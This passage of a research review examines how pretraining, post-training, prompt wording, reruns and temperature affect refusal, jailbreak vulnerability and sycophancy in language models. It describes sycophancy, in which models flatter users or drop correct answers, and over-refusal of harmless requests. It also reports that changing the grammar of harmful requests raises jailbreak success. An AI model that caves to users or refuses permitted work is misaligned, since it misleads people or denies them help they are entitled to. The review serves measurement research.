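The pretraining run matters at all three model sizes, but the results are not enough to predict how much it matters in larger ones. When the judge labels answers for harmfulness instead of refusal, the difference grows with size, from 0.064 to 0.165. Widely used commercial assistants have far more than 1 billion parameters, and repeating their pretraining is rarely affordable. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models, using about 15,000 GPU-hours for each.

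All 150 models also belong to one family with the same architecture. They went through the same two stages of post-training, without the reinforcement learning that many developers add. Another architecture or a longer post-training process could make models from different runs either more alike or less alike.

### The post-training seed is not the post-training method

The 19% share for post-training measures chance variation within one method. All 150 models received the same post-training examples, and the seed only changed their order. The main experiment held the post-training data and method constant, so the 19% does not measure how much vulnerability depends on the choice of either.

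A smaller experiment gives some idea of that effect. Chang and colleagues replaced the 110,800 safety examples with the same number from other public datasets and left the rest of post-training unchanged. The pretraining run still mattered under the new data, with a correlation of 0.966 for models from the same run and 0.788 for models from different runs. But models with the same base model and different safety data had a correlation of only 0.558, where Chang and colleagues had predicted more than 0.811. Changing the safety data therefore changed which jailbreaks succeeded more than changing the pretraining run did.

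Most of this effect came from one source of prompts, WildJailbreak. The correlation between models with different safety data was 0.390 on WildJailbreak prompts and 0.821 on the other jailbreak prompts. Only the original safety data included training examples from WildJailbreak, so safety data may matter most for prompts that resemble its examples.

The new safety data also lowered average vulnerability from 49% to 25% on the main recipe, and from 52% to 36% on a second recipe and 52% to 38% on a third. A new post-training seed typically changes the average by about 2 points. Two safety datasets that differ by 24 points are each 12 points from their midpoint, so they would add 12² = 144 to the variance. The recipe, run and seed together contribute a variance of about 24, so the choice of dataset would account for about 86% of the new total. With the smallest of the three drops, 14 points,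 it would still account for about 67%.

These percentages describe two datasets and assume that the other variance components would stay the same. Judge errors may also exaggerate the drop. In the human audits, 76% of the judge's non-refusal labels were correct for models with the new safety data, compared with 53% for the main set of models. The audits are too small to give a precise adjustment. The experiment also kept preference optimization the same, so it does not show how much changing the whole post-training method would matter.

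## Does the same post-training affect every base model equally?

The same post-training often affects base models differently. In the four-model grid, switching from recipe 1 to recipe 2 lowered refusal by 20 points on base model A and by 40 points on base model B. This difference is an interaction, so it cannot be attributed wholly to the recipe or to the base model. Suppose a laboratory replaces A1, which refuses 90% of harmful requests, with B2, which refuses 40%. If it changes the recipe first, refusal falls by 20 points with the new recipe and by another 30 with the new base model. If it changes the base model first, refusal falls by 10 points with the new base model and by another 40 with the new recipe. The data give no reason to prefer either way of dividing the 50-point drop.

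Such interactions are likely because post-training starts from the weights that pretraining produced, and every update depends on the current weights. In reinforcement learning, the model also learns from its own answers, so the starting model determines which answers the training can reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to write answers that score highly with a reward model, which is itself trained on people's choices between answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that RLHF increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting model's high-reward answers.

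The same reward can make one model agree with users more and another agree less. In an invented example, two models each start out agreeing with a user's false claim half the time, and the reward triples the odds of a well-written answer relative to a clumsy one. The first model agrees fluently and corrects the user clumsily, so its rate of agreement rises to 75%. The second corrects fluently and agrees clumsily, so its rate falls to 25%.

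### The last 500 million tokens of pretraining

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro gave identical post-training to models that differed only in the last part of their pretraining. They started with six copies of OLMo-2-1B that had been trained on 49 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They then trained each copy on 500 million more tokens from a different source: ordinary web text, web text with a different filter, writing about how AI systems should behave, safety text, mathematics or synthetic educational text. The safety text describes harmful requests and includes unsafe draft answers with critiques of them.

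Every branch then went through fine-tuning on the same 100,000 examples, some of which taught refusal, and preference optimization on the same 60,000 pairs of answers. The pairs rewarded helpfulness, so any loss of refusal was a side effect. Lu and his coauthors call this loss refusal erosion:

refusal erosion = refusal rate after fine-tuning − refusal rate after preference optimization

A branch can end with a high refusal rate because its rate started high or because it dropped little, and this measure isolates the drop. The table gives averages, in percent, over three sets of harmful requests and three seeds. The third row is a model that was not trained on the extra 500 million tokens.

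| Final pretraining text | After fine-tuning | After preference optimization | Refusal erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 89.5 | 57.3 | 32.2 |
| Safety text | 88.2 | 64.2 | 24.0 |
| None | 87.6 | 49.8 | 37.8 |

The safety-text branch started slightly lower than the web-text branch and ended about 7 points higher. Its drop was also smaller in logits (1.43, compared with 1.85 for the web-text branch), so the choice of scale does not explain the difference.

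When the variance of the first two rows is divided as in the four-model grid, preference optimization accounts for 97%, the pretraining text for 1% and their interaction for 2%. The interaction's share is small because preference optimization reduced refusals so much in both branches. But the interaction reverses which branch refuses more, so a developer who compared the branches after fine-tuning would have had no warning of the final difference.

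The gap also appeared under other kinds of post-training and in another model family.

| Post-training | Erosion, web text | Erosion, safety text |
|---|---|---|
| Preference optimization on AI-scored answers (main test) | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Preference optimization on human votes | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on number puzzles | 18.2 | 10.5 |
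| Preference optimization of Pythia-1B | 25.3 | 10.5 |

The reinforcement-learning tests rewarded only correct arithmetic. Both branches learned equally well, reaching about 59% accuracy on the first task and 40% on the second, so a difference in learning does not explain why the safety-text branch kept its refusals. The Pythia result is weaker evidence because its two branches already differed by about 5 points after fine-tuning.

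The timing of the safety text matters too. Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on the same safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders. Erosion averaged about 21 points when the safety text came last and 36 when it came first.

They counted an answer as a refusal if its opening contained one of ten stock phrases. This method could miss refusals worded differently or count answers that apologize and then comply. As a check, they relabeled answers to five prompt sets with WildGuard, the classifier that Chang and colleagues used. The safety-text branch's advantage was 9.3 points with the stock phrases and 8.2 with WildGuard.

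It is less clear what in the text protects refusal. The writing about AI behavior contained more explicit refusals than the safety text but gave no consistent protection. Synthetic educational text, which has nothing to do with safety, gave partial protection. After preference optimization, that branch's refusal rate did not differ significantly from the safety-text branch's. The safety-text branch also refused more harmless requests. The three seeds cover only fine-tuning and later stages, so the reported spread leaves out chance variation in the final pretraining window.

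The effect fades when the window is small relative to earlier training. When 500 million tokens were added after 49 billion tokens of training, the safety text's advantage was 9.1 points on the unfiltered test prompts. After 504 billion it was 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5 across seeds, and after 4 trillion it was about 0.5. From the 49-billion-token starting point, a window of 50 million tokens still gave a clear advantage, but 5 million gave almost none. For a model trained on 4 trillion tokens, a window of 1% would be 40 billion tokens, and the experiment did not test one that large.

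Other research fits the idea that pretraining affects how well a model's safety survives later training. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) tests models after pretraining, after standard instruction tuning and after further fine-tuning on mathematics. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) reports that recent studies found models with safety data in pretraining keep their safety better under later fine-tuning than models that receive it only in post-training.

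However, safety gains from post-training can survive later training for helpfulness, as they did in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026). The paper suggests that safety and helpfulness overlap more for agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, than for chatbots.

### Harmless fine-tuning and the seed

Users who adapt a finished model add another stage of post-training. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and Alpaca, two general collections of instructions and answers from which earlier researchers had removed safety-related questions. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five seeds and gave the resulting models 440 unsafe instructions. Their harmfulness score is the share of these instructions that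 a judge labels as fulfilled.

Fine-tuning raised the score substantially in all four combinations of model and dataset. Fraser and colleagues describe both starting models as instruction-tuned, but their download links lead to the versions without instruction tuning. The increases may therefore be weaker evidence about finished assistants than the paper suggests.

The seed alone could change the score noticeably. In the most extreme case, Llama models trained for four passes through Dolly scored between 0.73 and 0.82. Their answers were generated at a temperature of 0.7, so sampling noise accounts for some of that range. If five identical models each had a 0.78 probability of fulfilling each request, their highest and lowest scores would typically differ by about 0.05. Sampling noise alone would rarely produce a range of 0.09, but this was the widest of many ranges, so the seed's typical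 effect is smaller.

If each combination of base model and post-training were run only once, a 9-point difference between seeds would look like an interaction as large as the one between web text and safety text. Chang and colleagues could attribute 19% to the seed in their 49/32/19 split because they repeated the post-training.

Another test by Fraser and colleagues helps explain why the same data can affect models differently. They had Llama answer the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. Harmfulness was much lower than after fine-tuning on the original answers, although the questions and training method were the same. The damage therefore seems to depend on how much the training answers differ from what the model would already write. Since base models write differently, the answers in a dataset can differ more from one model's writing than from another's.

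### The origin of sycophancy

Early studies disagreed about whether base models are sycophantic. According to Yao and colleagues, Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found that both larger size and instruction tuning increased such agreement in Google's PaLM models. The blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of the 2022 tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy (*openai base models are not sycophantic at any size*). Two of the models agreed with the user 53% to 57% of the time, where 50% would be neutral.

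In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that people, and the reward models trained on their choices, often prefer a well-written sycophantic answer. This gave researchers a reason to suspect that preference training makes models sycophantic. Many later papers repeated this explanation, but Yang and colleagues point out that researchers rarely compared preference training with earlier training stages. Yang and colleagues made that comparison for the three models whose base and final scores appeared earlier, and added a test of whether a model drops a correct answer when the user objects. The table gives each base model's score, then the change in percentage points up to the end of fine-tuning, during preference optimization and in any later stages.

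| Test | Model | Base score | Up to the end of fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | −12.5 | −5.4 | −5.4 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | −17.9 | +3.3 | +4.1 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | −8.1 | −5.8 | +0.6 |
| Agreeing with opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | +20.4 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | +8.0 | +2.2 | +11.7 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | +12.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 |
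| Flattering or evasive advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | +35.4 | −2.4 | +0.3 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | +31.0 | +4.0 | −1.1 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | +27.0 | −0.8 | +0.3 |

Before fine-tuning, SmolLM3 also went through mid-training on a smaller, higher-quality mix of data, so its first change combines the two stages. Mid-training lowered its rate of dropping correct answers from 65.9% to 24.5%, and fine-tuning then raised it to 53.4%. Most of its increase in agreement with opinions came during mid-training.

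Preference optimization raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the increase in agreement and flattery came before this stage, although OLMo 3's agreement with opinions rose most in its final stage of reinforcement learning. All three final assistants were less likely to drop a correct answer than their base models were, so whether post-training as a whole raises or lowers sycophancy depends on the kind of sycophancy.

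These results do not rule out preference training as a cause. Models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, so its effects may have entered at the fine-tuning stage. Blank and colleagues also found a much larger effect with a different test, in which OLMo 3's own preference data raised its rate of abandoning correct answers by 20 points.

Yao and colleagues explain part of the disagreement by separating a model's lead, which is how strongly it prefers its own answer before the user makes a claim, from the push, which is how far the claim shifts that preference. The answer changes only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a base model with a lead of 1 logit changes its answer after a push of 1.5. If post-training raises the lead to 4 and the push to 3, the model keeps its answer even though the claim now shifts its preference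 twice as far.

In tests of 13 models from five lineages, base models already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's, and post-training made the typical gap 2 to 20 times as large. Across ten comparisons of this kind on four datasets, the base model and its released assistant favored the same source in 196 of 200 cases. When the user replied only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers, while every post-trained model gave them up more often than its base model did. Deference to a claim in the prompt therefore seems to come from pretraining, and giving way to an objection from post-training.

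*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) uses the same distinction to compare 56 models from six families, ranging from 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, under 13 ways of framing the prompt. Instruction tuning made some small models more likely to abandon a correct answer but usually made large models less likely to do so. Developers choose a model's size before pretraining, so the direction of post-training's effect here depends on the base model. One reason is that the lead grew faster with size in the instruction-tuned models than in the base models. Sensitivity to pressure also fell with size in the instruction-tuned models but rose slightly in the base models.

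The direction of post-training's effect can also differ between model families. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted how often a misleading cue, such as a user's suggested answer, turned a correct answer into the wrong one it favored. This happened between 11 and 280 times in each of four base models, and roughly 5,200 to 7,200 times in their assistants. Qwen2.5-7B showed the reverse, with 5,580 cases for the base model and about 3,680 for the assistant. Its developers had used earlier Qwen assistants to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may explain the exception, though they could not test it. If they are right, some effects of post-training had already reached the base model through its pretraining data.

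The other four families are harder to interpret because the figures are raw counts, and a base model that answers fewer questions correctly has fewer correct answers to lose. Yao and colleagues tested several of the same models and found that placing a claim before the question changed the answers of base models more often than those of assistants. The two teams used different cues and prompt formats, which may explain why their results conflict.

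### Attention heads that carry the user's opinion

Evidence from inside the models suggests that post-training can strengthen mechanisms that pretraining has already built. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components that move information from one position in a text to another. They gave a model the same question twice, once with a wrong opinion stated and once without. They then took one head's output from the run without the opinion and substituted it into the run with the opinion. An effect of 0 means the substitution did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the model's original preference for the correct answer.

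A small set of attention heads in the earlier layers carried the opinion, and heads in later layers retrieved the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, seven of the ten heads that carried the opinion most strongly were the same in the base model and in Meta's assistant.

| Average effect of the assistant's ten strongest heads | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion heads | 0.051 | 0.116 |
| Answer-retrieval heads | 0.117 | 0.118 |

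Post-training more than doubled the average effect of the opinion heads but barely changed that of the answer-retrieval heads. The increase for the opinion heads is probably larger than the general change, because Chen and colleagues picked the ten heads that were strong in the assistant. A line fitted through all the early heads has a slope of 1.33, which suggests a smaller increase. The comparison also covers only one pair of models.

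In a separate test, the assistant relied on a substantially different set of heads when an objection named no alternative answer. This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that deferring to a claim and giving way to an objection are separate behaviors.

### Before-and-after changes are not shares

If post-training amplifies an effect that pretraining created, the increase in the opinion heads' effect from 0.051 to 0.116 depends on both stages. Attributing 44% of the effect (0.051 / 0.116) to pretraining credits the whole increase to post-training, which is like choosing one of the two orders in the move from A1 to B2.

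Another problem is that shares of variance depend on which models the analyst includes. In Yang and colleagues' test of agreement with opinions, the difference between base model and assistant accounts for more than 99% of the variance across three base models and three assistants, but none of the variance among the assistants alone.

A before-and-after comparison can still show whether a behavior existed before post-training and how much one post-training process changed it in one base model. Testing whether another base model would have changed as much requires a design like Lu and colleagues'. They also tested their six branches for sycophancy, but the branches' ranking depended on how they scored agreement, so they found no stable effect of the final pretraining text.

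## How much do sycophancy and refusal vary with the prompt?

Sycophancy and refusal both vary widely across requests, and sycophancy also depends heavily on how the user presents a claim. Neutral changes in wording usually matter less, but they can shift a model's refusal rate by more than 10 percentage points.

### Items, rewordings and social cues

Suppose a sycophancy test includes a user who says, "I think the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon." An evaluator could create a new item by substituting a different false claim. They could also reword the same item neutrally, by changing "I think" to "In my view", or add a social cue, such as "I work in astronomy" or "I really need you to tell me I'm right".

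Researchers use "prompt variation" to describe differences in items, neutral rewordings and social cues, but these play different roles in a measurement. Items and neutral rewordings are facets of the test, so differences between them add measurement error. A social cue is a treatment that the evaluator applies to measure its effect. If a model changes its answer because the user sounds upset, that change is sycophancy, not measurement error.

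In an invented example, a model accepts a false claim 20% of the time when the user states it neutrally. When the user asks for reassurance, it accepts the claim 57% of the time under one wording of the request and 63% under another. The increase of about 40 points is the test's result, and the 6-point gap between wordings is measurement error. Pooling the two as "prompt variance" would make the test look unreliable, although most of that variance is the effect the evaluator set out to measure. In a mixed-effects model, the cue (neutral statement or request for reassurance) should therefore be a fixed effect, with wordings nested within cues. The interaction between target model and cue then measures how much more the request for reassurance raises acceptance in one model than in another.

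Researchers who reword a prompt can unintentionally change the task. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a test in which a user objects to a model's answer, with five wordings for each type of objection. Models appeared to abandon their answers 0.9% of the time under the original wording but 25% to 30% of the time under three of the others. Those three omitted the original's explicit request to reconsider, so models responded to the objection and ignored the question. For example, when the user claimed that the model's friends disagreed, models explained that they had no friends. Depending on the model, 50% to 99% of the apparent abandonments were replies of this kind.

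An answer that changes after a rewording might have changed anyway, so researchers can repeat the original prompt and count how often the answer changes. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), a study of medical decisions, about 3% of answers to an identical prompt differed from the model's usual decision. After rewording, the share stayed below 9%, which was not a statistically significant increase.

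*Framing Matters* (2026) tests whether models change their decisions when the prompt frames the decision differently, using neutral paraphrases as a baseline. Models changed their decisions 21 percentage points more often after one type of reframing than after a paraphrase, and 9 points more often after a second type. Making the story more vivid had no more effect than a paraphrase, so without the baseline, the changes that followed would have looked like a framing effect.

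### How the user's framing affects sycophancy

*SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) tested nine open-weight models, ranging from 3 to 70 billion parameters, on situations from three datasets. Each situation had eight versions. One was neutral, and one asked the model for its independent judgment. In the other six, the user expressed confidence, doubt or distress, asked for reassurance, or said that other people agreed or disagreed.

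| Dataset | Situations | Answer that counts as sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| SS | 3,777 statements that rest on an unsupported assumption | "Agree" |
| AITA-YTA | Online posts whose authors the community judged to be in the wrong | The author is not in the wrong |
| OEQ | 3,027 open-ended requests for personal advice | One that a GPT-4 judge considers an uncritical endorsement |

Their sensitivity score is the share of pairs of versions that receive different labels. Eight versions make 28 pairs, so if *m* versions get a sycophantic answer, the score for that situation is

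m(8 − m) / 28

The sensitivity score is 0 if all eight labels agree, 0.25 if one differs from the rest and 0.57 if they split evenly. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 0.234 on SS, about the same as if one label differed for each statement. A model that flatters the user in every version also scores 0, so Huang and colleagues report the sycophancy rate under the neutral prompt separately. On OEQ, Llama-3.1-8B gave sycophantic answers to 67% of neutral prompts but had a sensitivity score of 0.124.

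The sensitivity score equals twice the sample variance of a situation's eight labels. It is not a variance share, because it combines the effects of cues, wording and any rerun noise, and it isn't measured relative to differences between situations or between models.

Huang and colleagues also measured the effects of three individual cues, and checked these effects on a subset of items using two rewordings of each cue. The table shows the change in the sycophancy rate from the neutral prompt, in percentage points.

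| Cue | SS, original | SS, reworded | AITA-YTA, original | AITA-YTA, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for reassurance | +22.4 | +19.8 | +15.3 | +14.2 |
| Distress | −0.8 | +1.4 | +5.2 | +6.1 |
| Request for independent judgment | −19.6 | −18.2 | −4.2 | −2.9 |

On SS, asking for reassurance raised agreement by about 20 points under both the original wording and the rewordings. Rewording changed each effect in the table by less than 3 points. This probably understates how much wording matters, because each "reworded" figure averages two versions whose differences can cancel out.

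Some cues matter much less for questions with a definite answer. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, gave 14 open models about 42,600 factual questions, each with no opinion, a correct opinion or an incorrect one. They expressed the opinions in 21 framings, grouped into eight dimensions such as confidence, expertise and social pressure. A program scored each response by matching it against the text of the correct answer.

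The strongest framing presented the opinion as shared: "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, accuracy fell from about 57% to 28%. The next strongest framing attributed the wrong answer to an expert and lowered accuracy by 16 points. Whether the user claimed expertise or lacked it changed accuracy by at most 2 points, as did details about social pressure or the user's authority over the model. The framings with these details still affected accuracy because they all included a version of "I think the answer is X".

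Seo and colleagues point out that the shared framing may change the task, because a model could treat "What do we think?" as a request to continue a scenario. Each framing also had only one wording, so its measured effect includes any effect of that particular wording. They compare dimensions by the range between the highest and lowest accuracy, which tends to grow with the number of framings, and the outside-sources dimension had five framings while confidence had two. The ranges are therefore a rough guide to which dimensions matter most, and they don't measure how much of the variance each dimension explains.

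In the same data, sycophancy varied with the difficulty of the question. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a geography question, models gave up a correct answer 43% of the time on the hardest questions and 11% on the easiest.

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measured sycophancy without needing to know the right answer. They gave six models each prompt with opposite nudges, such as "It's certainly A" and "It's certainly not A". The prompts were 500 moral dilemmas, 500 choices between two answers to a question and 500 debate questions. The models replied with a single token at temperature 0, so no judge was necessary. The score is

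S = log₁₀[(p₊ + τ) / (p₋ + τ)]

Here p₊ is how often the model chooses A after a nudge toward it, and p₋ is how often it chooses it after a nudge away. The constant τ, one millionth, prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means that the nudge made no difference, and a score of 1 means that the model chose A ten times as often when nudged toward it as when nudged away.

| Prompts | Highest average score | Lowest average score |
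|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | Mistral Large 3: 0.52 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.13 |
| Choices between two answers | Mistral Large 3: 1.35 | Claude Opus 4.6: 0.25 |
| Debate questions | Gemma 3 4B: 0.66 | Claude Haiku 4.5: −0.06 |

A score of 0.52 means that Mistral chose a verdict about 3.3 times as often when the user favored it. The 1.35 is harder to interpret because it is an equally weighted average over 12 framings, and one framing's score of 5.97 contributes 0.5 of it. The model could score 5.97 only if it never chose A after the nudge away, and the exact score then depends on τ. If it had chosen A once in 500 prompts, the score would have been about 2.7.

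Grammar made a large difference in some models. When Llama 4 Scout chose between two answers, the command "Consider that it's certainly A" scored 1.83, while the question "Isn't it certainly A?" scored 0.02. Bhalla and Gligorić treat grammatical form as part of the social cue, but an evaluator who considered the two sentences neutral rewordings would report the same difference as a very large wording effect.

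Commands also had more effect when they expressed more certainty. However, the least certain command was the only one that ended in "will you?" or "won't you?", which may explain part of the increase.

The role a prompt assigns the model can matter even more. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, gave Llama-3-8B both sides of questions such as whether cats or dogs are better. On seven topics, the model agreed with the user 93% of the time when the prompt told it to act as a friend and share its genuine opinion, but only 5% of the time under neutral instructions and 2% when told to act as an expert. Buchan selected these topics because the model had agreed with both sides under the friend instructions. This selection exaggerates the drop but is unlikely to explain all of it.

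### Variance components for sycophancy

Percentage-point changes, ranges and log ratios cannot be converted into variance shares, because they don't measure the effect of framing on the same scale as the effects of items, models and reruns. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) do estimate variance components in *Talked Out of the Truth*. They tested five models that reason about images, using questions about clocks, pathology slides, mathematics and social stereotypes. After a model answered a question correctly, they repeated the test with a user who suggested a wrong answer, either plainly, as a belief, with conviction, as an expert or as the view of others. A panel of language models then judged whether the reasoning and the final answer were sycophantic.

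They fitted a logistic mixed-effects model to 13,548 observations on 388 items. Target model, dataset, cue and turn (whether the suggestion came with the question or after the model's first answer) were fixed effects, and the item was a random effect. The item component for sycophantic reasoning was 2.745 on the latent scale, where the noise term is always 3.29. The items' share is therefore

2.745 / (2.745 + 3.29) = 45.5%

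For final answers, the items' share was 46.4%. These shares leave out the fixed effects, so they describe only the variation that remains when the target model, dataset, cue and turn stay the same. The omitted effects are large. When the suggestion came with the question, the odds of sycophantic reasoning were about 43 times as high for the most susceptible model as for the least. The odds were about 15 times as high after a plain statement as after an expression of conviction. Including these effects in the total would lower the items' share.

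The analysis may understate how much sycophancy varies with the prompt. Sycophantic reasoning was much more common on pathology questions (63%) than on stereotype questions (14%), but the analysis attributes this difference to the dataset rather than to individual items. It also excludes every item that a model got wrong without pressure, so it provides little evidence about how models treat a user's claim when they don't know the answer.

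In a smaller test, Islam and colleagues estimated the effects of items, cues and rewordings together. They tested four wordings of each of the five cues on 136 items, which gave 7,134 labeled answers. They report standard deviations in log-odds, and squaring these gives the variance components. The shares below also include the fixed noise term.

| Source | Standard deviation | Variance | Share of one answer's variance |
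|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 2.26 | 5.11 | 44% |
| Target models | 1.43 | 2.04 | 18% |
| Social cues | 0.94 | 0.88 | 8% |
| Rewordings of a cue | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2% |
| Noise term | 1.81 | 3.29 | 29% |

The 8% for cues measures only how much the five cues differed from one another. Every answer in this analysis followed some cue, so the figure can't show how much pressure matters in general. It is also imprecise. If the five cues were a random sample of possible cues, their share could be anywhere from about 3% to 41%, with the other components held constant. The same calculation gives a narrower range for the twenty wordings, about 1% to 4%.

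Wording accounts for a share of only 2%, but it can noticeably change a published rate. Models gave in 47% of the time when the user said "It's X" and 68% when the user said "The correct answer is X". Across all five cues, a wording's rate typically differed from its cue's average by 6 or 7 points. Wording can also affect how the cues rank. A plain statement was the most effective cue on average, but an expert's claim ranked higher in one of the four sets of wordings.

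### Refusal under rewording

Most of the evidence on refusal consists of rates and counts. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 open models on three harmless classification tasks, with nine versions of the instructions. The models were also told to answer as one of 15 personas, such as a Christian or a Black person. They refused 1.4% of requests to compare the meanings of two sentences, 5.6% to rate politeness and 14.7% to rate offensiveness.

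Individual models refused between 0% and 87% of the offensiveness requests. Two Llama 2 models account for most of the average refusal rate, which falls to 5.1% without them. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that personas and wording matter less in newer models, where the task and the choice of model matter more. However, their nine prompt versions combine three phrasings with three response formats, so some differ in more than wording. Two of the formats tell the model to answer only with a label, and models refused more often when the format was open-ended.

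The effect of a rewording can also differ between models. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models on requests from criminal law work and found that an opening attributing the request to a lawyer or a supreme court made them refuse more often. For three of the models, the table shows how many of 200 requests each refused under two wordings of the supreme court opening.

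| Model | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 15 | 16 |
| Apertus | 29 | 55 |
| Gemma | 43 | 34 |

Rewording barely affected Llama, but it nearly doubled Apertus's refusals and reduced Gemma's. Gemma refused more often than Apertus under the original wording and less often under the new one. This kind of interaction between target model and wording can change a ranking. Two wordings are too few for a useful estimate of the interaction's variance component.

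*Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) tests how the grammar of a request affects refusal. It uses 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that resemble them, each written in eight forms, including commands, statements and questions. Depending on the form, Gemma-2 2B complied with 0 to 24 of the harmful requests and 70 to 92 of the harmless ones. The two forms in which it refused harmful requests most often were also the two in which it refused harmless ones most often. Grammar therefore seems to affect how readily the model refuses in general, as well as how it responds to harm.

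Klerings and colleagues also gave 16 models ten tries at each harmful request and counted a request as successful if the model complied at least once. Compared with the original commands, the most effective form raised the success rate by 15 to 71 points, depending on the model. These increases measure the worst case, since they come from the most effective of eight forms and the most compliant of ten answers. A model that complies with a request 5% of the time will comply at least once in ten tries with a probability of

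1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

For Gemma-2 2B, the largest increase was 24 points with a single answer at temperature 0 and 60 points with ten tries. The ten-try figures help assess robustness against a persistent attacker, but they greatly overstate how much an innocent choice of wording would change an ordinary refusal rate.

Post-training partly determines how sensitive a model is to grammar. Klerings and colleagues found that commands were heavily overrepresented in three public post-training datasets. Training on more varied grammar lowered the worst-case success rate from 85% to 8%.

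### Reruns and temperature

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how much refusals vary across reruns and temperatures. Larsen gave four models 876 harmful requests at four temperatures, with five sampling seeds per temperature, producing 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the judge, labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The flip rate is the share of requests whose responses did not all receive the same label.

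| Flip rate (%) | All 20 answers | 5 answers at temperature 0 | 5 answers at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3 | 9.2 | 22.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3 | 5.1 | 23.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7 | 12.0 | 18.4 |

A flip rate rises with the number of answers and is not a variance share. If a model refuses a request 99% of the time, a set of five answers will contain a flip about 5% of the time, and a set of 20 about 18%. The rate also depends on the labels. With three labels, the flip rate averaged 24.9% over the four models, but it fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as compliance and to 11.4% when he counted it as refusal.

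A model's answers to the same request can differ between runs even at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable next token. Qwen 2.5 gave the same text with all five seeds for only 18% of requests, and Llama did so for 73%. Larsen attributes this to rounding differences when GPUs process many requests together. Seo and colleagues used software settings that prevent such differences and asked for answers of only a few words. When they ran 268 of their questions five times, each question got the same answer every time.

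The judge caused some of the flips. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave the same answer all five times to each of 154 requests, but for nine of those requests the judge did not give the identical answers the same label.

Larsen also asked how well a single answer represents a model's usual behavior. For Llama 3.1 8B, with a different judge, an answer's label matched the majority label of all 20 answers to the same request 92.5% of the time. This figure combines four temperatures, although most evaluations use one. When Larsen compared answers only with others at the same temperature, agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

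The instability is concentrated in certain topics. Llama's labels for a request were counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of the 20 agreed. This was true of 89% of the requests about copyright but none of those about self-harm. Rerun noise measured on one set of requests may therefore not predict the noise on another.

### Why rerun noise shrinks in an average

A model's refusal rate can stay stable even when many of its individual responses flip between refusal and compliance. Suppose a model always refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests and refuses each of the other 100 half the time. About 50 labels will change from one run to the next, but the changes in each direction mostly cancel, so the refusal rate stays near 95% and typically differs between runs by about 0.7 percentage points.

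Now suppose the evaluator puts the same introductory sentence before every request, and rewording that sentence typically shifts the refusal rate by 3 percentage points. The table gives each source's variance in squared percentage points.

| Source | One label | Share | Average of 1,000 labels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reruns | 250 | 52% | 0.25 | 3% |
| Items | 225 | 46% | 0.225 | 2% |
| Shared wording | 9 | 2% | 9 | 95% |

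Averaging 1,000 labels divides the variance from reruns and items by 1,000, because each label has its own random draw and its own item. All the labels share the same introductory sentence, so its effect doesn't shrink. Rewordings could therefore account for only 2% of the variance in a single answer in Islam and colleagues' test and still change average rates by 6 or 7 points. If the evaluator had reworded each request separately, most of the wording effect would have averaged out too.

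Changing the temperature, like changing the shared sentence, can shift the answers to many requests in the same direction. In Larsen's data, full compliance was least common (3.0%) at temperature 1, even though labels were generally less stable there than at temperature 0. Larsen suggests that high temperatures may produce less coherent answers, which could reduce full compliance without making the model safer.

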